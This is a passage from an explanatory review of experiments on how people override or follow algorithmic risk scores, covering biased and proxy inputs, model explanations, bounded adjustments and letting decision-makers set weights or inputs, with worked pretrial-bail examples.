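The two models made the same recommendation for each of the 14 biographies, so the groups differed only in whether they saw inputs and which ones. The researchers chose the biographies so that the models were right about eight and wrong about six. All six errors followed gender stereotypes, since the models labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

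The table combines results from an earlier version of the paper by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023) with rates calculated from them.

| | No explanation | Task words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recommendations overridden | 40.4% | 39.0% | 43.5% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 58% | 54% | 60% |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 27% | 28% | 31% |
| Final answers that were correct | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |

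Participants who saw gendered words overrode 4.5 percentage points more recommendations than those who saw task words, and 3.1 points more than those who saw no explanation. Even without an explanation, people overrode wrong recommendations about twice as often as correct ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. Neither explanation made them better at this, and the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant.

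The model that relied on words like "husband" was exactly as accurate as the one that used task words, so a participant who reasonably inferred that it was worse at identifying professors would have gained nothing from that inference. The AI was unusually inaccurate on the biographies the researchers chose. If people overrode a better model at the same rates, the extra overrides would do more harm. With a model that was right in 90 cases out of 100, people who saw gendered words would correct 6 errors and introduce 28, while people who saw no explanation would correct 6 and introduce 24.

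The explanations did change which people participants made mistakes about. The next table shows how often participants' final answers were wrong for men and women in each occupation.

| | No explanation | Task words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male teachers called professors | 58.9% | 67.0% | 60.4% |
| Female teachers called professors | 39.9% | 47.1% | 44.2% |
| Gap for teachers | 19.0 points | 19.9 points | 16.2 points |
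| Male professors called teachers | 21.9% | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| Female professors called teachers | 41.3% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
| Gap for professors | 19.3 points | 24.1 points | 9.7 points |

For professors, showing people the gendered words behind the AI's prediction halved the gap between mistakes about women and mistakes about men. About half of the reduction came from fewer mistakes about women, and the other half from more mistakes about men. An employer who wants errors shared equally might call this an improvement, but anyone who looked only at the smaller gap could wrongly conclude that people had learned to spot the AI's mistakes.

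Explanations that showed task words widened the gap for professors, because participants became more willing to accept that a man was a professor. The model behind those explanations made the same stereotyped errors as the other model, but people had less reason to suspect them. An explanation that lists only arrests and missed court dates might likewise reassure a judge, even if the scores are less accurate for some groups than for others.

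Schoeffer and colleagues also asked the people who had seen explanations to rate the AI's fairness from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.53 for task words and 2.54 for gendered words. People who gave the lowest ratings had overridden 52 percent of recommendations, while those who gave the highest had overridden 31 percent. The researchers asked about fairness after the task so that the question wouldn't influence decisions. People may therefore have overridden the AI because it seemed unfair, or rated it as unfair partly because they had often disagreed with it. Lower ratings were associated with more overrides of both correct and wrong recommendations.

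The experiment can't show whether people objected to gendered words for normative or predictive reasons. One participant may have thought it sexist to infer someone's job from "she", while another may have thought that "she" barely helped predict the job. Chan's lending experiment gives better evidence of a normative objection to using race and gender, because it controlled for people's expectations about repayment.

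### When the biased input is a proxy

Many models leave out race and gender but use other inputs that carry information about them, called proxies. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) examined whether people notice bias that works through a proxy. Participants predicted whether applicants on a small-loans website would repay on time. Most of each applicant's profile came from real data, but the researchers added either the applicant's gender or the applicant's university. Some universities were women's colleges, so the university was a proxy for gender.

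Goyal and colleagues trained the models to be biased against women. In each round of ten applicants, the AI predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input contributed to the prediction. The researchers did not mention fairness until after the first round.

The charts helped people notice the bias when gender itself was an input, but not when the bias came through the university someone attended. This is understandable, since a chart can accurately show that attending a particular university lowered a prediction without showing that most of that university's students are women.

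The charts also made people more likely to agree with the biased predictions, whether the bias was direct or came through a proxy. Their decisions became less fair, as measured by how equally men and women received favourable predictions. So people could recognize that the AI was biased and still agree with it more than people who had seen no chart.

This conflicts with the results of Schoeffer and colleagues and of Chan, who found that signs of gender or race bias led to more overrides. One possible reason is that Chan's participants decided whether to give someone a loan, while Goyal and colleagues asked for a prediction, and a person who thinks it unfair to use gender can still believe that the prediction is right. The difference from Schoeffer and colleagues may also come from the inputs shown. Their participants saw either gendered words or task words but never both, while Goyal and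 colleagues' loan profiles showed gender beside inputs that sound sensible, such as the size of the loan. This would not explain Chan's result, because Chan's participants also saw sensible financial inputs and still overrode the AI more often.

After the first round, the researchers told participants that the AI favoured one gender, and told some of them how strongly each university was associated with women. When the bias came through the university, people who were told both facts became more aware of the unfairness and made more favourable predictions about women. Learning only about the bias had a similar effect if people could also see the charts. Participants may partly have been responding to what they thought the researchers were looking for, since they had just been told that the AI was biased. Their predictions may also have become more equal without becoming more accurate.

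These results matter for risk scores because many objections to the scores concern proxies. Virginia's sentencing score doesn't use race, so an explanation could never list race as a reason for a high score. It might list prior arrests, but a judge would have to know from another source about the bias in policing that experts described in Nyarko and colleagues' survey. Explanations can also be designed to hide the use of a sensitive input. Schoeffer and colleagues cite Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), who built misleading explanations by replacing sensitive inputs with correlated ones that seemed legitimate.

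### A visible model and an unusual case

Apartment prices are a better subject for testing whether explanations help people correct a model's errors, because few people have moral objections to inputs such as the number of bathrooms. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* reports four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a model. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight inputs, but both versions made the same predictions for ordinary apartments, and everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment.

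In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they had learned how it worked. They also said they were more confident in their model than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input model. But their own estimates were no closer to their model's predictions than the other group's were. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had adopted their model's predictions.

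The researchers then tested a case where following the model was a bad idea, a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model values each bathroom at $350,000 regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it prices this apartment $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical one-bathroom apartment. People who saw the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who didn't, even though seeing the weights should have made the problem obvious.

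The second experiment, which divided all prices by ten to make them more typical of the United States, had the same result. In the third, participants estimated every price before learning about the model. The researchers could then calculate the weight of advice, which was about the same for the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one. Seeing the model's weights also no longer made participants worse at correcting the price of the unusual apartment, perhaps because they had already looked at the apartment carefully.

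The fourth experiment tested whether people were overlooking the strange layout. Some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again followed the bad prediction more closely than people who didn't. With the warning, both groups moved further from the prediction and no longer differed significantly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights had given people too much to read and distracted them from the apartment.

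They also suggest that a false belief about what the model used may have helped people in the first two experiments. Participants had to guess each prediction before seeing it. Those who couldn't see the weights seemed to assume the model would take the odd layout into account, so they guessed too low. Their low guesses may have pulled down their own estimates, making those estimates more accurate. This can't be the whole explanation, because seeing the weights still did harm in the fourth experiment, which didn't ask for guesses.

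A judge could make a similar mistake with the 30-year-old whose four missed court dates all fell during one hospital stay. If the explanation lists "four missed dates, 16 points", she can check the arithmetic and find nothing wrong. A note that all four dates were in the same month might be more useful, because it would show her what is unusual about the case. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' study, forecasters also improved once they knew which features the algorithm used, without seeing any weights.

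### Explanations that match existing beliefs

Decision-makers already have their own ideas about which inputs matter when they see an explanation. Wan and colleagues studied how these ideas affect the way professionals respond to explanations, in a field experiment at a European public employment service between October 2019 and June 2020. A model with 95 inputs rated each newly registered person's risk of long-term unemployment as low, medium or high. Counsellors could keep the rating or replace it with their own, and then reported their confidence in the final rating on a scale from 1 to 5.

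Counsellors in three job centres saw each rating along with the six inputs that SHAP ranked as most important for it. Counsellors in three other centres saw only the rating. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024), a later paper on what appears to be the same experiment, reports 79 counsellors with explanations and 77 without.

The researchers inferred counsellors' beliefs from the inputs that best predicted their final ratings, rather than asking them. These inputs included age, a social integration subsidy and previous long-term unemployment. The researchers then counted how many of these inputs were among SHAP's top six for each person. The table shows average confidence, calculated from their regression.

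| Matching inputs | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.88 | 3.63 |
| Four or more | 3.73 | 3.77 |

Seeing an explanation made little difference to counsellors' confidence when it matched what they seemed to believe, but lowered their confidence by a quarter of a point when nothing matched. Wan and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as favouring what one already thinks. They worry that a counsellor who is equally right about two people will feel surer about the one whose explanation sounds familiar, and may give that person more help.

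However, losing confidence after a mismatch isn't always a bias. An experienced counsellor who knows what keeps people out of work has some reason to doubt a model that relies on other factors. To tell whether the loss of confidence was justified, we would need to know whether ratings with familiar explanations were also more accurate, which the paper's analysis doesn't test.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers randomized six job centres but tested significance as though they had randomized individual ratings. Differences between the centres could therefore account for some of the result. The researchers reply that the effect was larger when matching and non-matching explanations differed more, which differences between centres wouldn't easily explain. The inferred beliefs are uncertain too, because counsellors saw the model's ratings before making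 their final ones and may have been influenced by them.

Wan and colleagues also looked for inputs associated with overrides. Counsellors tended to raise the model's rating for people who were not EU citizens and for those who had left school after the ninth grade. They tended to lower it for people who had a college education, received the subsidy, or had previously been unemployed for a long time. Yet counsellors' own final ratings were higher for people with either of the last two characteristics. Counsellors may have thought that these characteristics increased risk by less than the model assumed, like the judge who would give youth 5 points instead of 15. But the model probably already rated many of these people high, and a counsellor can only change a high rating by lowering it.

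The paper doesn't report whether explanations changed how often counsellors overrode the model. If explanations affect judges' confidence in the same way, showing that youth raised a score could make judges differ more from each other. A judge who thinks young defendants are dangerous would find her belief confirmed, while one who thinks age hardly matters would have a new reason to doubt the score.

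### Counterfactuals

People might find it easier to use an explanation that describes what would change the result. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared four groups, with 236 participants in total, in an online experiment on Dutch house prices. One group received no explanation, one saw SHAP scores, one saw a single counterfactual, and one saw interval counterfactuals, which gave ranges of values for inputs such as living area and garden size that would lower the predicted price by €50,000.

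When participants estimated prices with the AI's prediction in front of them, those who saw intervals were more accurate than those who saw no explanation. SHAP scores and single counterfactuals didn't significantly improve accuracy. In a later round, participants chose for each house whether to use the AI's estimate or their own, and the interval group chose the AI more often than the group without explanations.

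The advantage of intervals is uncertain, because the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not statistically significant. Intervals also didn't help people predict the AI's output for a new house. But in the apartment experiments, people who saw the complete formula of a two-input model could predict its output well. Explaining a complex model one case at a time may help people with that case without teaching them how the model works.

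The experiment also doesn't show that intervals helped people decide when to trust the AI. Participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, so anything that led them to use the AI more often would usually have improved their accuracy. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that testing whether trust is well placed would require varying the AI's accuracy, which they didn't do. When the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house, every group chose the AI in most cases and the effect of intervals disappeared.

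Schoeffer and colleagues make the same point about accuracy in general. An explanation that merely increases trust will seem helpful if the model is good and harmful if the model is bad. They cite a review by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), which found that in most studies explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. One exception is an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019) on detecting deception, where explanations made people much more accurate.

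### Which views the results support

For race and gender, the results mostly support the view that people override scores to express their beliefs about which inputs should count. People overrode more recommendations when they saw that the AI used these inputs, and Schoeffer and colleagues found that the extra overrides were no more likely to correct its mistakes. The loan study is an exception, although its participants made predictions rather than decisions. The effects were also modest, at 3 to 7 percentage points, so many overrides could have other causes. Many of Chan's participants chose not to look at the explanation, so it couldn't influence them.

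The same moral belief often has no effect when the input is a proxy, because people don't recognize what it stands for. If judges rarely object to a score that uses arrests or postcodes, they may not have realized that it uses race indirectly, so we can't conclude that they would accept this.

The results for ordinary inputs, such as the number of bathrooms, give more support to the two sceptical views. Learning the weights didn't affect how closely people followed the model for typical apartments, as we would expect if other causes mattered more. In three of the four experiments, it also made people worse at correcting an obvious error, which fits the view that thinking about a model's inputs doesn't usually improve on its predictions. The view that overrides are corrections had the most support when people received a different kind of help, such as a warning that a case was unusual or a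 list of the inputs the model used. But none of the online experiments gave participants private information as important as a new allegation at a child protection hotline, so they didn't test that view where it is strongest.

Age is harder to classify, because none of these experiments showed a judge how much of a young defendant's score came from his age. If she learned that 15 of his 35 points came from his age, she might release him more often without forecasting any better.

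## Changing the inputs or the question instead of relying on overrides

Even after seeing an explanation of a score, a judge still has to decide whether to override it for each defendant. A court could instead ask her a narrower question, limit how far she may move the score, let her set the weights in advance, remove an input that people object to, or choose which facts she sees. Each option suits a different explanation of why people override scores. For example, removing an input makes sense if judges override scores because they have moral objections to it, but it doesn't help a judge who has relevant information that the model lacks.

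### Asking for an adjustment instead of a forecast

If overrides correct for what the model leaves out, an agency could ask people only for that correction. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) consider systems in which an algorithm makes the final prediction and uses a person's judgement as an input. Traditionally, the person gives her own forecast. They propose instead asking her how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information that only she has.

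The 30-year-old in the earlier example has a score of 36, and his four missed court dates all fell during a hospital stay. The right adjustment is −16. If the court asks the judge for a forecast, she also has to weigh his age and attendance record, and she doesn't weigh them the same way every day. She might answer 28 on Monday and 12 on Tuesday. She could give the 28 because she knows something worth 8 points, or because she knows something worth 16 and was feeling harsh, and an algorithm that receives the 28 can't distinguish the two. If the court asks only for the adjustment, her inconsistency about age and attendance is less likely to affect her answer.

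Ibrahim and colleagues prove that random error of this kind makes the adjustment more useful than the forecast. The advantage grows as people make more random error in handling facts the algorithm already uses, and shrinks as they make more error in handling their private information. The table illustrates this with a simplified calculation and invented numbers. Private facts change a defendant's risk by 8 points in a typical case (the standard deviation), and the algorithm gives the judge's answer the fixed weight that works best. Without the judge's answer, the algorithm's mean squared error would be 64.

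| Judge's random error with shared facts | Judge's random error with private facts | Squared error if she gives a forecast | Squared error if she gives an adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4 points | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| 8 points | 4 points | 35.6 | 12.8 |
| 16 points | 4 points | 51.8 | 12.8 |
| 8 points | 8 points | 42.7 | 32.0 |

In the first row, the two questions work equally well, and Ibrahim and colleagues likewise find no gap for perfectly consistent forecasters. This holds even if the judge is consistently wrong. If she always gives youth 5 points instead of 15, the algorithm can learn this from past cases and correct for it, but not for the inconsistency that Dawes complained about.

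Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions. The method resembles the prompt in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* to adjust only for private information, but here the algorithm determines the final result, so it can give less weight to adjustments that have tended to be too large.

A judge still needs to know which facts the score covers, or she may count them twice when she adjusts it. The question also doesn't let judges raise moral objections, so one who thinks young defendants deserve mercy may be tempted to make up a private fact.

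### Allowing only small changes

An agency that thinks overrides mostly do harm might prefer to ban them, but officials may then refuse to use the model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested a compromise. Participants used nine facts about each high school student to predict how the student had ranked on a maths test. They could use a model that had the same nine facts, and they knew its predictions were wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average.

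In the first experiment, with 288 people in a university laboratory, 32 percent chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76 percent when people could move each forecast by up to 10 points, and 73 percent when they could replace half of the forecasts with their own.

The size of the permitted change made little difference to whether people chose the model. In a second experiment with 816 online participants, 47 percent of those who couldn't change the model's forecasts chose to use it. That share rose to 71 percent among those who could move the forecasts by up to 10 points, 71 percent with a limit of 5 points, and 68 percent with a limit of 2. People didn't use the whole allowance, and those limited to 2 points moved the forecasts by 1.33 points on average.

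Being allowed to adjust a forecast by up to 2 points would be of little use to someone who wanted to correct a model that is typically wrong by 17.5 points. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecast, but not a lot. In a further experiment, allowing adjustments of up to 5 points increased people's willingness to use another person's forecasts about as much as their willingness to use an algorithm's. This is consistent with the view that much of people's reluctance to follow a score has causes other than their beliefs about its inputs.

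The third experiment measured the loss of accuracy over two rounds of ten forecasts. The table shows the average errors in the second round, when participants could choose their method.

| Method chosen | Average error in percentile points |
|---|---|
| Model, with changes of up to 10 points | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, with unlimited changes | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts | 24.5 |

People who chose different methods may also have differed in skill. But the researchers randomly offered each person either limited or unlimited changes, and those offered limited changes made smaller errors. After the first round, people were about equally satisfied with either option.

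The experiment favoured tight limits because none of the participants had private information. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that a limit could reduce accuracy when people know something important that the model leaves out. Suppose a court lets judges move the invented pretrial score by up to 5 points. A judge who thinks the model overweights youth can lower a 20-year-old's score from 39 to 34 and release him. A 30-year-old who missed seven court dates during one long hospital stay has a score of 48, although his risk is 20. The judge can lower his score only to 43, so she has to detain him. The limit restricts the size of a correction whatever the reason for it, so it can block a well-founded override while allowing a doubtful one nearer the cutoff.

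### Letting people choose the weights

Dawes held that experts are better at choosing inputs than at combining them. An employer who agrees could let managers set the weight of each input once and have a formula apply those weights to every applicant. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The effects of autonomy in mechanical prediction on perceived stakeholder perceptions* with 269 online participants who had hiring experience. Each participant predicted the job performance of 40 applicants from a cognitive ability test score, a conscientiousness test score and an unstructured interview rating. The table shows how closely predictions matched performance under four methods.

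| Method | Average correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Own judgement | 0.16 |
| Own adjustments to a prescribed formula's predictions | 0.28 |
| Formula with self-chosen weights | 0.31 |
| Prescribed formula, unchanged | 0.36 |

Self-chosen weights achieved a correlation of 0.31, nearly double the 0.16 from unaided judgement, and the prescribed formula achieved 0.36. If the people who chose weights and those who used unaided judgement held similar beliefs about the inputs, most of the loss from unaided judgement came from applying those beliefs inconsistently, and less came from the beliefs themselves.

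Participants who kept some control felt much more in charge than those who had to follow the prescribed formula, but their stated willingness to use the method was only 0.28 standard deviations higher, and the lower end of the uncertainty interval was zero.

Two earlier studies of university admissions found larger gains. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2021), in *The Autonomy-Validity Dilemma in Mechanical Judgment Procedures*, asked 150 students and then another 192 to predict applicants' first-year grades. Participants were more willing to use a formula whose weights they had set than an optimal formula they couldn't change, by 0.54 standard deviations in the first study and 0.81 in the second. The optimal formula always predicted better. The differences in willingness are based on what participants said they would use, and in the first study they only imagined the optimal formula making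 the predictions.

*The autonomy‐validity dilemma in mechanical prediction procedures* (2022), the journal version of the admissions studies, reports that participants who set the weights themselves made slightly better predictions when they knew how well each input predicts. The information didn't help when participants relied on their own judgement or adjusted the optimal formula's predictions, perhaps because they couldn't apply it consistently.

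In a court, this method would turn a judge's private belief about youth into a published number. If she sets youth at 5 points, every young defendant before her gets the same discount, and she can't quietly give it only to white defendants. She could choose the 5 points for predictive or moral reasons. But if each judge sets her own weights, a defendant's score depends on which judge he gets. If the whole court agrees on one set of weights, most judges will again use weights they didn't personally choose.

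### Letting people choose the inputs

Less evidence supports letting people choose a model's inputs. *User Studies in Human-Feature-Integration* by Li, Lefebvre and colleagues (2025) describes two pilot studies in which people chose inputs for a model that would assess them. In the first, participants imagined that an AI would predict their salary for a hiring manager from their age, education, experience and job sector, and they suggested further facts it should consider. Of the 41 people included in the analysis, 25 preferred an AI that used their suggestions and only 3 objected to it. However, participants didn't think their suggestions would make the AI more accurate.

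In the second study, 58 people picked the five facts about their health that they would most want a model to use. Most were confident in their choices, yet most would have preferred a computer to choose. Neither study tested whether the chosen facts improved predictions.

Li and colleagues report that in Cheng and Chouldechova's experiment, letting people edit outputs reduced aversion more than letting them edit inputs. Together with Kornowicz and Thommes's null result, this suggests that letting people control the inputs increases reliance less than letting them control the final number. However, none of the experiments here let officials choose the inputs for real decisions.

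### Dropping an input

If judges override scores because they think youth shouldn't count, the court could stop counting it. The simplest way is to give everyone the average number of youth points. In the invented score, 30 percent of defendants are under 23 and get 15 points, so the average is 4.5. Every score then becomes 24.5 points plus 4 for each missed date. The 20-year-old and the 40-year-old with one missed date each would both score 28.5, instead of 39 and 24.

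The change switches the recommendation for young defendants with up to two missed dates from detention to release. It also switches the recommendation for older defendants with exactly three missed dates from release to detention, because their scores rise from 32 to 36.5. If the original score was accurate, the court would now detain an older defendant whose risk is 32 percent and release a young one whose risk is 43 percent.

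A judge who only wanted mercy for the young may dislike raising older defendants' scores. The court could leave those scores unchanged by removing the youth points without adding the average to anyone's score. Scores would then be 4.5 points too low on average, and 15 points too low for young defendants. That may be acceptable if the court describes the scores as a basis for recommendations and no longer as estimates of risk.

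Dropping an input treats all defendants alike, unlike lenient overrides in individual cases. But it also takes the input away from judges who didn't object to it. And if Grgić-Hlača and colleagues are right that many objections to inputs rest on doubts about relevance, the court may give up accuracy to satisfy people whom outcome data could have persuaded that the input was relevant.

### How a proxy can bring the input back

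The arithmetic above leaves the points for missed dates unchanged. Developers might instead delete age from the data and refit the model, and other inputs could then take its place.

Suppose the data include whether defendants live with their parents. Of every 100 defendants, 25 do, and 20 of those 25 are under 23. Of the other 75, 10 are under 23. Suppose also that living with parents has no connection with misconduct once age is known, and that missed dates are equally common in every group. A model that includes age would add no points for living with parents. A model without age will add points for it, because people who live with their parents are usually young. On average they are 0.8 × 15 = 12 points riskier than older defendants with the same attendance record, while everyone else is 10/75 × 15 = 2 points riskier. The new model therefore starts at 22 and adds 10 points for living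 with parents. The table shows the scores of four defendants with one missed date each.

| Defendant | Original score | Youth points averaged | Refitted without age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, lives with parents | 39 | 28.5 | 36 |
| 20, lives elsewhere | 39 | 28.5 | 26 |
| 40, lives with parents | 24 | 28.5 | 36 |
| 40, lives elsewhere | 24 | 28.5 | 26 |

Most young defendants still score above the cutoff, now because they live with their parents rather than because of their age. The model also now recommends detention for the 40-year-old who lives with his parents, although nothing about him suggests extra risk. A judge who would have objected to points for youth may also miss this bias, as participants in Goyal and colleagues' loan study often missed bias that came through an applicant's university.

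Developers can avoid this problem by keeping age in the data while they estimate the weights, and only then replacing the youth points with 4.5. They would have to keep collecting age to do this. But if young defendants miss more court dates, they will still have higher scores on average, because missed dates predict misconduct independently of age.

### Choosing which inputs a person sees

Some overrides come from mistaken beliefs about how much an input matters. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) analyse an algorithm that works around such beliefs or corrects them. The algorithm chooses which facts a person sees but gives no score, so she makes the prediction herself.

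In their model, the outcome is a weighted sum of independent inputs, each on a scale with an average of zero and a variance of 1. The person uses her own weights for the inputs she sees and ignores the rest. If she is right about the average outcome, her expected squared error is

sum over inputs shown of (her weight − true weight)² + sum over inputs hidden of (true weight)²

Showing a judge an input therefore reduces her error only if the weight she gives it is closer to the true weight than zero is. Suppose youth should add 15 points to a defendant's risk score. A judge who adds only 5 should still see the defendant's age, because she is wrong by 10 points with it and would be wrong by 15 without it. A judge who would add more than 30 points would predict better without knowing the defendant's age.

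Noti and colleagues give the example of a doctor who can use three tests with true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. She thinks the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15, so she greatly overestimates the most informative test. She learns a test's true weight after using it once.

| Tests she uses | Error for the first patient | Error for each later patient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| All three | 0.2525 | 0 |
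| Second and third only | 0.0925 | 0.09 |

For a single patient, the algorithm should withhold the best test, because the doctor would do worse with all three tests than with none. But if it always withholds that test, she never learns how to read it. By the third patient, teaching her has produced less total error than withholding the test (0.2525 compared with 0.2725). Based on the same figures, if the algorithm discounts the future, teaching is worthwhile when each patient counts for more than 64 percent as much as the one before.

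Noti and colleagues prove that no strategy is better for the algorithm than choosing one set of inputs and showing it every time. The best set becomes more informative as the algorithm gives more weight to the future or the person learns more efficiently. They also ask whether an algorithm that fits its choices to a person's mistaken beliefs is simplifying the problem for her or manipulating her. Teaching raises a different difficulty, because a lesson that benefits later patients disadvantages the first one.

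The results are mathematical and would be hard to apply to a court. A judge can see roughly how old a defendant is, even if the algorithm leaves age out. The model also assumes that a person's weights approach the true ones as she gains experience with an input. But a judge who exaggerates the danger of youth will detain many young defendants and never find out which of them would have come back to court.
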